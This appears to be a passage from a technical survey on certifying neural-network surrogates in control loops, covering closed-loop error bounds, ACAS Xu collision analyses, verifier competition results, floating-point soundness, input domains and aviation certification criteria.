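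In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) give a theoretical argument against such gates. They study searches for new materials and designs, where a surrogate ranks candidates and a costly experiment reveals their true quality. They construct a case in which a procedure that counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate with probability one, without running any experiments. They conclude that "a surrogate cannot participate in the decision to trust the surrogate".

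Their remedy is to let the surrogate propose anything but base every certified conclusion on true evaluations. Surrogate errors then can't make a certificate wrong, although they can still waste experiments. The Simplex switch applies the same division to control by using only the plant's state and the backup controller's known abilities.

Supporters of confidence-based gates can argue that the source of a score does not matter if engineers calibrate it against the reference function. Ma and Zhao's result allows this, because it excludes only predictions that stand in for measurements. Engineers can continue the calibration while the surrogate is in service. If a loop runs at 10 Hz and a background process sends a random 1% of accepted inputs to the 100 ms solver, the process makes 360 comparisons an hour and uses 1% of one processor's time. After a little over eight hours without a bad result,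 the operator could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted input in 1,000 is bad, if the sampled inputs are far enough apart to count as independent. The claim applies only to the inputs from those eight hours, and Ma and Zhao add that any such audit is no longer valid once engineers retrain the surrogate or its inputs drift.

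## Does a bound on the surrogate make the closed loop safe?

Most of the bounds described so far apply to a single call to the surrogate, but a collision or an overload results from many calls and from how the plant moves between them. Some engineers certify the surrogate alone and cover the controller and the plant in a separate argument. Others think a safety certificate has to cover the whole loop.

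Certifying the surrogate alone fits normal engineering practice. Under aviation standards, engineers break system requirements down into component requirements, then verify each component against its own. A bound on the surrogate needs no model of the plant, and it stays valid if engineers reuse the surrogate elsewhere with the same input domain. Clavière and colleagues object that this breakdown fails for neural networks, because the only specification of a network's behaviour is usually a set of examples. They propose verifying the complete system and setting no requirements for the network. Their objection is weaker for surrogates, because the reference function gives the correct output for every input. But engineers still have to establish how closely the surrogate must match that function.

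### How errors accumulate

Consider two copies of a loop that start in the same state. One uses the reference function and moves from state $x$ to $F(x)$ in each step. The other uses the surrogate and moves from $\hat x$ to $\hat F(\hat x)$. Suppose that one step with the surrogate never ends more than $\varepsilon$ from where the reference function would have taken the loop, and that $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so a step multiplies any existing gap by at most $L$. Then

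$$|\hat F(\hat x) - F(x)| \le |F(\hat x) - F(x)| + |\hat F(\hat x) - F(\hat x)|,$$

and the gap $e(k)$ after $k$ steps satisfies

$$e(k+1) \le L\,e(k) + \varepsilon, \qquad e(k) \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap can reach about 11.6 after 50 steps if $L = 1.1$, but it stays below 0.1 indefinitely if $L = 0.9$. The same bound on the surrogate can therefore be enough in one loop and useless in another, because $L$ depends on the plant and the reference controller, not on the surrogate.

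The bound $\varepsilon$ must hold at the states that the surrogate's own loop visits. The direction of the errors also matters. If $L = 1$ and every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the gap is 0.5 after 50 steps. Independent errors of the same size with random signs would typically add up to about 0.07.

A surrogate for the plant model inside a predictive controller accumulates prediction error only over the length of each plan, because the controller measures the real state before planning again. For 20 steps at $L = 1.1$, the accumulated error is at most 0.57.

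The formula gives no useful bound for ACAS Xu, because no finite $L$ holds for the loop near a switch between advisories. The networks' scores vary continuously, but the aircraft follows only the advisory with the best score, so a tiny error in a score can change a strong left turn into a strong right turn.

### The error as a disturbance

Robust control makes the error bound part of the controller's design. Suppose the gap between the planned and actual state follows $z_{k+1} = 0.9\,z_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is the effect of the surrogate's error and never exceeds 0.01 in size. If $|z_k|$ is at most 0.1, then $|z_{k+1}|$ is at most $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1$, so a gap that starts within 0.1 stays within 0.1. If the state must not exceed 1, the designer plans with a limit of 0.9, and the surrogate's error cannot push the actual state above 1.

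The chemical reactor's controller, with its command tolerance of 0.0051, follows this approach. The two sides have little left to dispute about such a design, because the designers have already proved the part of the argument that concerns the loop. A proof that the surrogate stays within the tolerance would complete the argument. The design loses some performance because the plant has to keep away from its limits, and if the error is large enough, there may be no design that works.

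Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the idea to errors in the estimated state, which is the kind of error a virtual sensor makes. They fix the controller $\pi$ and treat the estimation error $e$ and any outside disturbance $d$ as moves by an opponent:

$$\dot x = f\big(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d\big).$$

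A program works backwards in time to compute, for each state, how close to failure the worst possible errors and disturbances could bring the plant. If that distance is positive, the state is safe. The program can find the worst error exactly for a linear or tabulated controller. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a verifier to bound the commands the network could issue, then assume the worst command within those bounds. The result is sound, but loose bounds can make a safe loop fail the check.

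Treating the surrogate's error as an adversarial disturbance is pessimistic, because a surrogate makes the same error every time it receives the same input, whereas an adversarial disturbance can take whichever value does the most harm at each moment.

Another approach models the plant with a neural network and searches for commands that keep the predicted state safe. An exact search requires solving a slow mixed-integer program in every control cycle. In *Real-time safe control of neural network dynamic models with sound approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) instead enclosed each ReLU between Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth curves with easily computed bounds, and prepared a worst-case safety condition in advance. They report that this runs 10 to 100 times faster than the mixed-integer method and still guarantees safety. The guarantee covers only the network's predictions, so any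 difference between the network and the real plant must be bounded separately.

### Computing every state the loop can enter

Reachability analysis puts the actual surrogate into the loop and computes a set that contains every state the loop can enter. Clavière and colleagues start from a small box of initial states. For each control period, a program encloses the plant's motion at every instant under the current command, then uses bound propagation to find all commands the surrogate might issue next. It continues with a separate copy of the box for each command. If no box ever overlaps the failure set, the loop is safe for every initial state in the starting box.

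The exact problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, so the program computes enclosures of the true set instead, and these tend to grow. Suppose the true set is a square that rotates by 3° a second, as the intruder's relative position does during a strong turn. Each second, the program rotates its current enclosure and draws a new upright square around it, with sides $\cos 3^\circ + \sin 3^\circ \approx 1.051$ times as long. After 20 seconds, the enclosure has about seven times its original area, though the true set has not grown.

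Boxes also don't record which states lead to which commands. If the network commands a left turn in one half of a box and a right turn in the other, the program must consider both turns for every state in the box. With five possible advisories, 20 steps could produce $5^{20}$ boxes, or about 95 trillion. Clavière's team kept at most five boxes by repeatedly merging the two closest ones with the same advisory, which loosened the enclosure further.

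*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), divides current tools into two classes. Some pass sets of states through the plant and the network in turn, which handles more state variables but gives looser bounds. Others encode the plant and the network together as one combinatorial problem, which gives tighter bounds but takes far more computation. Most tools of both kinds work forwards from the initial states. FaBRIC also works backwards from goal and failure states, even when the plant is nonlinear. Once a forward set lies inside a region from which every path reaches the goal, FaBRIC can stop following it. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods on a set of benchmarks, but still describe a trade-off between precision and scale.

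### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

Clavière and colleagues analysed encounters at a single altitude in which the network-controlled aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder flies straight at 600. The network-controlled aircraft detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and followed each for up to 20 seconds of flight, splitting the difficult ones. In 12 days on a 24-core machine, they proved 90.3% of the initial states safe, but only about 75% of those in which the intruder approaches from the front left or front right.

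The other 9.7% are undecided. Some of them must be real failures whichever network or table is in use, so the proof could not have reached 100%. Under the study's assumptions, the aircraft cannot begin to turn until one second after detection. If the intruder is exactly head-on, even a strong turn then moves the aircraft only about 490 feet sideways before the two draw level, and the study counts any separation under 500 feet as a collision.

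Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions instead, and covered the full range of speeds and distances the networks were designed for. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could find the network's advisory for each grid state simply by running it. The method therefore works for networks of any size. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

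The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the same initial state also led to a collision in the original system without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

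They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions. In level flight, there were on average 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulations. Across 150 million simulations, the fastest colliding aircraft under network control flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Julian's earlier simulations included sensor noise, so they could not show whether the noise or the networks caused the remaining collisions.

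Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, with the aircraft's speed restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checks for collisions once a second, and they describe a standard extension that would cover the time between checks. The proof does not apply to the original system, but engineers could install the rounding step along with the network. The original system allows a collision at 964 feet per second, just below the restricted range.

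Reluplex had proved several properties of these networks, yet they still cause collisions. This is direct evidence that proofs about single advisories do not make the closed loop safe. It is weaker evidence about bounds on the surrogate's error, because the proved properties did not limit how far the networks could deviate from the table, and the table itself might fail in some of the same encounters.

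### Random accelerations

A worst-case proof fails if the intruder is allowed to manoeuvre freely, because some sequence of manoeuvres will probably cause a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds the probability of a near-collision. (Its lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The paper studies VerticalCAS, an open-source system that issues climb and descent advisories and is loosely modelled on the ACAS X family.

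In their model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or hold its vertical speed. The aircraft under network control responds to each advisory one second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates in the wrong direction. The team divided the states into cells and used a verifier to find the set $A_c$ of advisories possible in each cell $c$. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and leads somewhere in the set of cells $C_i(a)$ after advisory $a$, the bound on the collision probability is

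$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c').$$

The random accelerations enter as probabilities, while everything the verifier could not settle enters as a worst case.

For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near-collision is at most 0.0605 from any starting state and at most 0.0473 if both aircraft begin in level flight. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In a smaller test with a fixed intruder speed, the first bound was 1.0, which is true of any probability. Splitting the cells where the result varied most lowered the bound to 0.0268 but raised the computing time from under three minutes to almost two hours.

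These figures apply once an encounter has begun, so they are not comparable with a target per flight hour. They also depend on the assumed probabilities. The guarantee does not cover real intruders that accelerate harder than the model allows.

### Fourteen surrogates in a coupled simulation

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) compared offline error with closed-loop behaviour. The reference function is a solver that computes how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in every grid cell at every time step of a simulation of a collapsing star. The surrogate's outputs feed into the next step, so the simulation is a closed loop, though without a physical plant. The study measured how many steps the simulation ran with each of 14 networks before it broke down.

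Networks with larger one-step errors survived for more steps, with a rank correlation of +0.73. The networks came from two families, and those trained only on the dense core had both larger errors on the common test set and longer survival than those trained on the whole star. After controlling for family, the correlation was −0.04. Thümmler and Kuroda therefore reject the interpretation that accuracy does harm, and conclude that offline error is no use for ranking these surrogates.

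With so few networks in each family, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but two of its other results support the conclusion. In one pair of networks, offline error differed by only 3%, yet one network survived 56 steps and the other 397. When the team ran a single network through two implementations whose outputs agreed to about 15 decimal places, one passed 2,000 steps and the other failed at step 293. The loop evidently amplifies small differences enormously, as the formula predicts for $L$ above 1. Training the network to react less strongly to the quantities fed back to it increased survival by about 36% without changing its accuracy per step.

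The study also tested a gate that sends unfamiliar cells to the solver. Let $d$ be the share of cells sent there, $g$ the cost of the gate and $r$ the cost of the network, both relative to one call to the solver. The gate saves time only if

$$g + d + (1-d)\,r < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < \frac{1-g-r}{1-r}.$$

With the measured values $g = 0.39$ and $r = 0.17$, the gate has to send fewer than 53% of cells to the solver. It sent 96.8% to 99.7%, because the surrogate had driven the simulation into states far from its training data. The gated simulation ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times its original speed. A better surrogate would have helped little, since the gate sent 99.7% of cells to the solver with one network and still sent 98.1% with another that lasted four times as long. Even a surrogate that took no time could have made the simulation only about 1.2 times as fast, because the solver accounts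 for less than a fifth of the running time.

The gate prevented crashes, but the central density still drifted, which a check for crashes alone would have missed. In a run where the solver handled 99.88% of cells, the density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps. The drift was almost perfectly linear, as expected when small errors are always in the same direction.

The offline figures in this study are average errors on recorded data, and none of the networks had a proved worst-case bound. The results are therefore evidence against choosing a surrogate by its test error, but not against a robust design with a proved $\varepsilon$ and an $L$ below 1, since nobody had such a design for this simulation.

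These results also apply only partly to physical control. The evidence comes from one code and, for the closed-loop runs, one type of star. A controller measures the plant in every cycle and can correct part of the error, whereas a simulation has no measurements to correct it. A simulation can also enter states that no real plant could reach, as happened here when the entropy rose to eight times its physical maximum. The closest parallel in control is a virtual sensor or digital twin that runs for a long time on its own outputs. Errors matter much less when the surrogate approximates a control law for a well-damped plant.

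### From the simulated plant to the real one

Every closed-loop proof described here concerns a model of the plant. If the model's own error per step is at most $\mu$, then $\varepsilon + \mu$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula. With $L = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.03$, the gap between the planned and the real trajectory can reach 0.4. A perfect surrogate would reduce it only to 0.3, so improving the model could reduce the gap more than improving the surrogate.

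Recorded plant data show only the largest mismatch observed so far, so the true $\mu$ may be higher. Testing whole trajectories on the real plant avoids relying on the model but gives only a statistical answer.

Idealised models are better for exposing danger than for establishing safety. If a network causes collisions even when sensors are perfect and aircraft follow commands exactly, it is unlikely to be safe in worse conditions. But a safety proof under the same assumptions does not cover a pilot who responds late or an intruder that turns.

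An experiment could show when a bound on the surrogate is enough to make the closed loop safe. Engineers would measure $L$ and $\mu$ for several physical plants, from strongly damped to unstable, before any test. For each plant they would train about 30 surrogates of the same design on the same domain, each with a proved $\varepsilon$. That number would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the bound and closed-loop performance. They would publish the predicted limit on the gap, $(\varepsilon+\mu)/(1-L)$ wherever $L$ is below 1, then run every surrogate on the real plant and on its simulator, and compare both with the reference controller. If the real gaps stay within the predicted limits, and the limits are narrow enough to show that the plant is safe, engineers can certify the surrogate alone for plants of that kind. A gap that exceeds its limit on the real plant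 but not in the simulator would suggest that $\mu$ was underestimated. If the limits hold but are too wide to be useful, as expected from the formula for unstable plants, the certificate has to cover the whole loop.

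## Do the assumptions of a proof hold in operation?

Engineers can test one assumption behind a closed-loop proof by measuring how far the real plant departs from its model. A proof about the surrogate alone makes other assumptions. The verifier analyses an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, and engineers choose the set of inputs and write the requirement that the network has to meet. Critics of the proof view doubt that the idealised network, the input set or the requirement matches the installed system, and that verifiers can handle networks large enough to be useful.

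### Why exact verification is hard

The Reluplex paper proves that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause names three variables or their negations, and holds if at least one of the three is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold.

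To build the network, represent each variable by an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", let $s = x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3$. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$ is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The first output below therefore reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second uses the tent-shaped function from the proof examples, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, to exclude inputs such as 0.5:

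$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big].$$

An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, as well as the many scheduling and design problems that translate into 3-SAT. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

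This result concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it does not predict how long a particular surrogate will take to verify. One benchmark in the annual competition for verifiers uses the same kind of translation, on formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take $2^{100}$ runs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 of these networks, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

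### What verifiers solve now

The table shows some of the competition's results for alpha-beta-CROWN, which came first, and PyRAT, which came third. Each query requires a proof or a counterexample for one property of one network. The time limits are averages over each benchmark's queries.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
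| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s | 100% | 92% |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 100% | 10% |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 99% | 58% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min | 100% | 83% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% | 35% |

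Verification tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Reluplex needed days for its slowest property, while three tools in the competition answered each of the 186 queries within two minutes. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. PyRAT did far better on VGG-16 than on a quadrotor problem with 275 parameters. The VGG-16 queries cover small changes to single images, some to just one pixel.

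The power-flow queries are closer to what certifying a surrogate requires, but each one covers only loads near a single known load profile. The benchmark's designers also chose the ranges and limits so that a simple gradient search would not easily find a failure. Giraud's bounds, which cover loads from 60% to 100%, are therefore a better guide to what engineers can prove about a grid surrogate. The safety-certificate benchmark covers the whole state space, but with at most six state variables.

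These results also depend on expertise. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. A deliberately simple tool, which runs a gradient search and then bound propagation without splitting the domain, solved 46%. Its developer intended it to indicate what people without specialist knowledge can achieve.

### Wrong answers

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer, including the winner, which gave one. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on a benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, so errors are not confined to large networks. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many of the errors were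 false proofs.

The true numbers may be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and need a valid counterexample from another tool to show that a proof is false. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* that it is hard to tell whether a claimed proof is sound when no tool can find a counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN claimed proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed queries for which a gradient search found a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false claim. ACT's claims may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

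Some benchmarks, including the 3-SAT networks and SoundnessBench, have known answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary searches. The only recorded error by alpha-beta-CROWN was on SoundnessBench, and the only one by the tool CORA was on the 3-SAT networks. Similar errors could have gone unnoticed on benchmarks without known answers.

### How rounding can break a proved property

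Computers keep a fixed number of digits, about seven in the single precision that many networks use, and round after each operation. The order of additions can then change the result. Take this function on the domain $[0.5, 1]$:

$$y = 1 - \big((x + 10^8) - 10^8\big).$$

In exact real arithmetic, $y = 1 - x$, so a verifier can prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so $x + 10^8$ rounds to $10^8$. Subtracting $10^8$ then leaves zero, which makes $y$ equal to 1, and the property fails over the whole domain. The property holds again if the software combines the two large constants first, so the same weights can be safe on one processor and unsafe on another.

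Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such large cancelling terms, but a malicious supplier could add them. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses roundoff errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this for image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using the verifier built by Tjeng's team. They first adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the image's class. They then used the verifier to find the small change that came closest to altering it. Finally, they added random changes on the scale of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to the pixels, whose values run from 0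 to 1, until rounding made the network assign a different class. They ran a separate search for each of five implementations of the same network layer available in PyTorch, because the implementations round differently.

The attack relies on a proof with almost no margin, so engineers can defend against it by proving a slightly stricter limit. For a sum of $n$ products, the standard bound on the rounding error is

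$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8},$$

whatever the order of the additions, unless a number becomes too large or too small to store normally. For 50 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most 0.0003. The reactor's controller tolerates 0.0051, so this would use only a small part of its tolerance, although later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. For the bracket in the example with $10^8$, the formula allows an error of more than 30, which would warn an engineer not to rely on the proof.

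### Outward rounding and integer networks

Verifiers can include this allowance in every step. With outward rounding, a verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that its own rounding cannot exclude a possible output. It must also widen the range by the largest error the installed code could make. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers did this for code that adds up products directly, but that whether the approach works well for faster, more complicated algorithms remained to be studied. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a central processor, but they rely on graphics processors for large networks.

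Even the competition cannot settle every borderline case, so two tools can earn full points for opposite answers. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network in a fixed version of a standard program. If the output meets the required conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not penalise another tool for claiming a proof.

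Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another solution. These store weights and intermediate values as small integers, often 8-bit. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows, so a verifier can analyse exactly the function the chip computes.

The proof has to cover the quantised network rather than the original. If 8-bit weights span the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart and rounding can move each weight by up to 0.004. The weighted sum in a neuron with 50 inputs of size 1 could then change by up to 0.2, about 40 times the reactor's tolerance. Quantisation also adds jumps to the function, and the verifier must enclose them or represent them with extra integer variables.

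The competition includes an extreme case, traffic-sign classifiers in which nearly all parameters are +1 or −1. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool produced a proof. The lack of proofs may be due more to the classifiers than to the verifiers, since a property with a counterexample cannot be proved. On analogue hardware, a proof would also have to cover the device tolerances.

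### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

The verifier can make a proof as easy to check as a counterexample by recording the proof's steps for a separate, much simpler program to confirm.

For the earlier two-neuron network with a limit of 1.5, the record would list the cases $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ with the contradiction in each, such as $1.5 < x \le 1$ in the first. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the domain and that the inequalities in each case contradict one another. In a larger network, each case may involve thousands of inequalities, so the verifier supplies a multiplier for each inequality that makes the weighted sum of the inequalities a contradiction such as $1 \le 0$. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do in exact fractions.

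The checker does no searching, so its code can be short enough for people to review thoroughly. But the record can be very long. If a verifier splits a problem into a million cases, it has to justify every one, and some true properties probably have no short proof because verification is so hard in general. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring competitors to supply checkable proofs. A checked proof covers rounding in the installed network only if the inequalities allow for it.

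### Choosing the input domain

Engineers usually describe the domain as a box, with a minimum and a maximum for each input. Verifiers handle boxes well, and the limits are easy to take from a sensor's specification or an operating manual. But a box ignores relations between inputs. In a boiler drum that contains both water and steam at equilibrium, the pressure determines the temperature, from about 1 bar at 100 °C to 86 bar at 300 °C. A box over both ranges includes 300 °C at 1 bar, which cannot occur in the drum. If the surrogate's largest error lies there, the certified error bound will be larger than any error that can occur in operation.

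The problem is greater for images. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after a camera moves along one axis or turns about another. A single number describes each movement, but the benchmark encloses the resulting images in a box over 5,376 pixel values. Almost none of the images in that box correspond to a camera position. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 queries, but the movements are on the scale of 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than a moving robot would make.

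Engineers can exclude many impossible inputs by adding inequalities that relate the input variables, as in the power-grid proofs. For images, they can use a second network to generate the surrogate's input. In another of the competition's benchmarks, this network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers (a distance and four values for the surroundings), and the verifier varies only those numbers. The proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate, so it may not cover fog if that network's training images contained none.

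Excluding impossible inputs can also be a mistake. A failed pressure sensor could report 1 bar while the drum is at 300 °C, and the surrogate would then receive the excluded pair. Engineers therefore have to decide whether the domain describes states of the plant or readings from its sensors. If a separate check rejects inconsistent readings, the smaller domain is enough.

No choice of range can cover a condition that the surrogate has no input for. If a braking-distance surrogate receives the aircraft's speed and weight but nothing about ice, the same input has different correct answers on dry and icy runways. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes research on robust image recognition for often considering only small, bounded changes to pixels, when real disturbances include rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Supporters of proof can fairly reply that random tests in a simulator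 have the same limitation, since they vary only the conditions that engineers thought to include.

### When sensors drift

If a proof covers temperatures from 20 to 80 °C, a range check can detect that a sensor reading of 81 °C falls outside it. But if the true temperature is 82 °C and a drifting sensor reads 79 °C, the check passes. The theorem still holds for an input of 79 °C, but the surrogate computes its output for a plant three degrees cooler than the real one. Clamping causes a similar problem. Replacing a reading of 90 °C with 80 °C keeps the surrogate's input inside its domain, but the resulting command is computed for 80 °C rather than the measured temperature.

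If engineers can show that the sensor drifts by at most 3 °C between calibrations, they can accept only readings from 23 to 77 °C, which guarantees that the true temperature is between 20 and 80 °C. They also need to prove that the command is safe for every true temperature within 3 °C of the reading, which is a stronger property than safety at the measured temperature alone.

### What the property leaves out

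The competition's power-flow benchmark checks power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 80 MW each. All four properties can hold, but if a storm disconnects one line, the other has to carry 160 MW, its protection switches it off, and the area they supply loses power. Grid operators normally require the grid to survive the loss of any single line, but none of the four properties covers this, so a verifier could prove all of them for every load in the domain without ruling out the blackout. To cover the loss of a line, the verifier would have to repeat the line-limit proof with each line removed in turn.

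A small tolerance can leave a gap too. Li and colleagues describe stability proofs that use a function $V$ of the plant's state, which is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere. To show that the plant approaches the set point, engineers prove that $V$ falls at every step. It cannot fall at the set point itself, so a simplified version of the condition lets $V$ rise by less than a small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and ten steps a second, $V$ could rise by almost 0.86 in a day without breaking the condition. The team's code example uses a stricter one:

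$$V_{t+1} < 0.9\,V_t + 10^{-6}.$$

Once $V$ is below $10^{-5}$, this condition keeps it there for as long as the state stays in the domain.

Engineers also sometimes replace part of a system to make it easier to verify. For a competition benchmark on database lookup, the designers trained a single large network to replace a tree of smaller ones, because the step that chooses between networks was difficult for verifiers to handle. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The proofs apply to the replacements, so engineers need further evidence before relying on the proofs for the original systems.

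Supporters of proof can answer that a written property at least lets reviewers look for omissions. But *Science of Safe AI* notes that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. Engineers can instead require a surrogate to stay close to its reference function, but that requirement omits any hazard that the function's designers overlooked.

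### Which assumptions a running system can check

When the system starts, a program can compare a checksum of the stored weights with that of the verified file. It can also run the model on a few hundred recorded inputs and check that the outputs match the recorded ones bit for bit. This will often reveal a changed software library or processor setting, though a difference that affects only rare inputs could go undetected.

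Checking that the inputs lie inside a box takes two comparisons per input, or 204 for the heat exchanger's 102 inputs, which is fast enough for almost any control loop. Comparing redundant sensors reveals drift unless they all drift in the same way. A controller can also compare each predicted state with the next measurement and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds the model error that the proof assumed. By then the assumption has already failed, so the plant needs enough margin for a fallback to act.

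A running system cannot check whether the verifier was sound, so engineers have to establish that beforehand by checking the proof or confirming the result with an independently written tool. A monitor also cannot detect a hazard that its designers never defined. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of correct answers at run time as a general limit on monitoring. For a surrogate, the reference function can often supply the correct output a little later, but if the reference omits the same hazard, the two outputs will agree and comparing them will not reveal it. Engineers then depend on hazard analysis before installation and incident reports afterwards, and each hazard they add to the requirements needs a new proof.

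## Which evidence certification authorities accept

Certification authorities set their criteria for automatic control systems long before anyone proposed putting a neural network in one. In civil aviation, they apply a probabilistic criterion to the whole system and a non-probabilistic one to its software. A learned surrogate is software with a measurable error rate, so it fits neither criterion easily.

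### Failure rates for systems, a process for software

Aviation regulators classify each way a system can fail by its worst effect. A failure that would prevent a safe landing is catastrophic and may occur at most about once in $10^9$ flight hours. The limit is $10^{-7}$ per hour for hazardous failures, which could kill a few people on board, and $10^{-5}$ for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins. The catastrophic limit comes from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

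$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

Engineers show compliance with a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of components. If two independent computers each fail with probability $10^{-5}$ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability $10^{-10}$. This method works for hardware because parts fail at random, at rates engineers can estimate from service records.

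A software bug is a design error present in every copy from the first day. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers therefore assign a program a level instead of a failure rate. Level A is for software whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B hazardous, C major and D minor. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. The objectives cover writing requirements, tracing code to them, reviewing the work and testing it. Meeting them all doesn't establish a failure probability. Using levels avoids the problem Butler and Finelli described, that nobody can test software for long enough to show a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

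### Why a surrogate fits neither part

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the mismatch between machine learning and DO-178C from the point of view of three aerospace companies. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, because training sets the weights and no single weight has a meaning by itself. Surrogates have a partial advantage over, say, image classifiers, because their main requirement can be to stay within a tolerance of the reference function, which engineers can check at any input they choose.

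Test coverage is a harder problem. At Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A rule that brakes only if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is above 80 knots needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. But a neural network performs practically the same operations on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. One test at $x=0.2$ would fully cover the surrogate with the narrow spike without revealing the spike.

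Testers following DO-178C also divide inputs into classes that the code should treat alike, and test a few values from each. In a ReLU network, inputs that activate the same neurons form such a class, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have far more classes than anyone could test.

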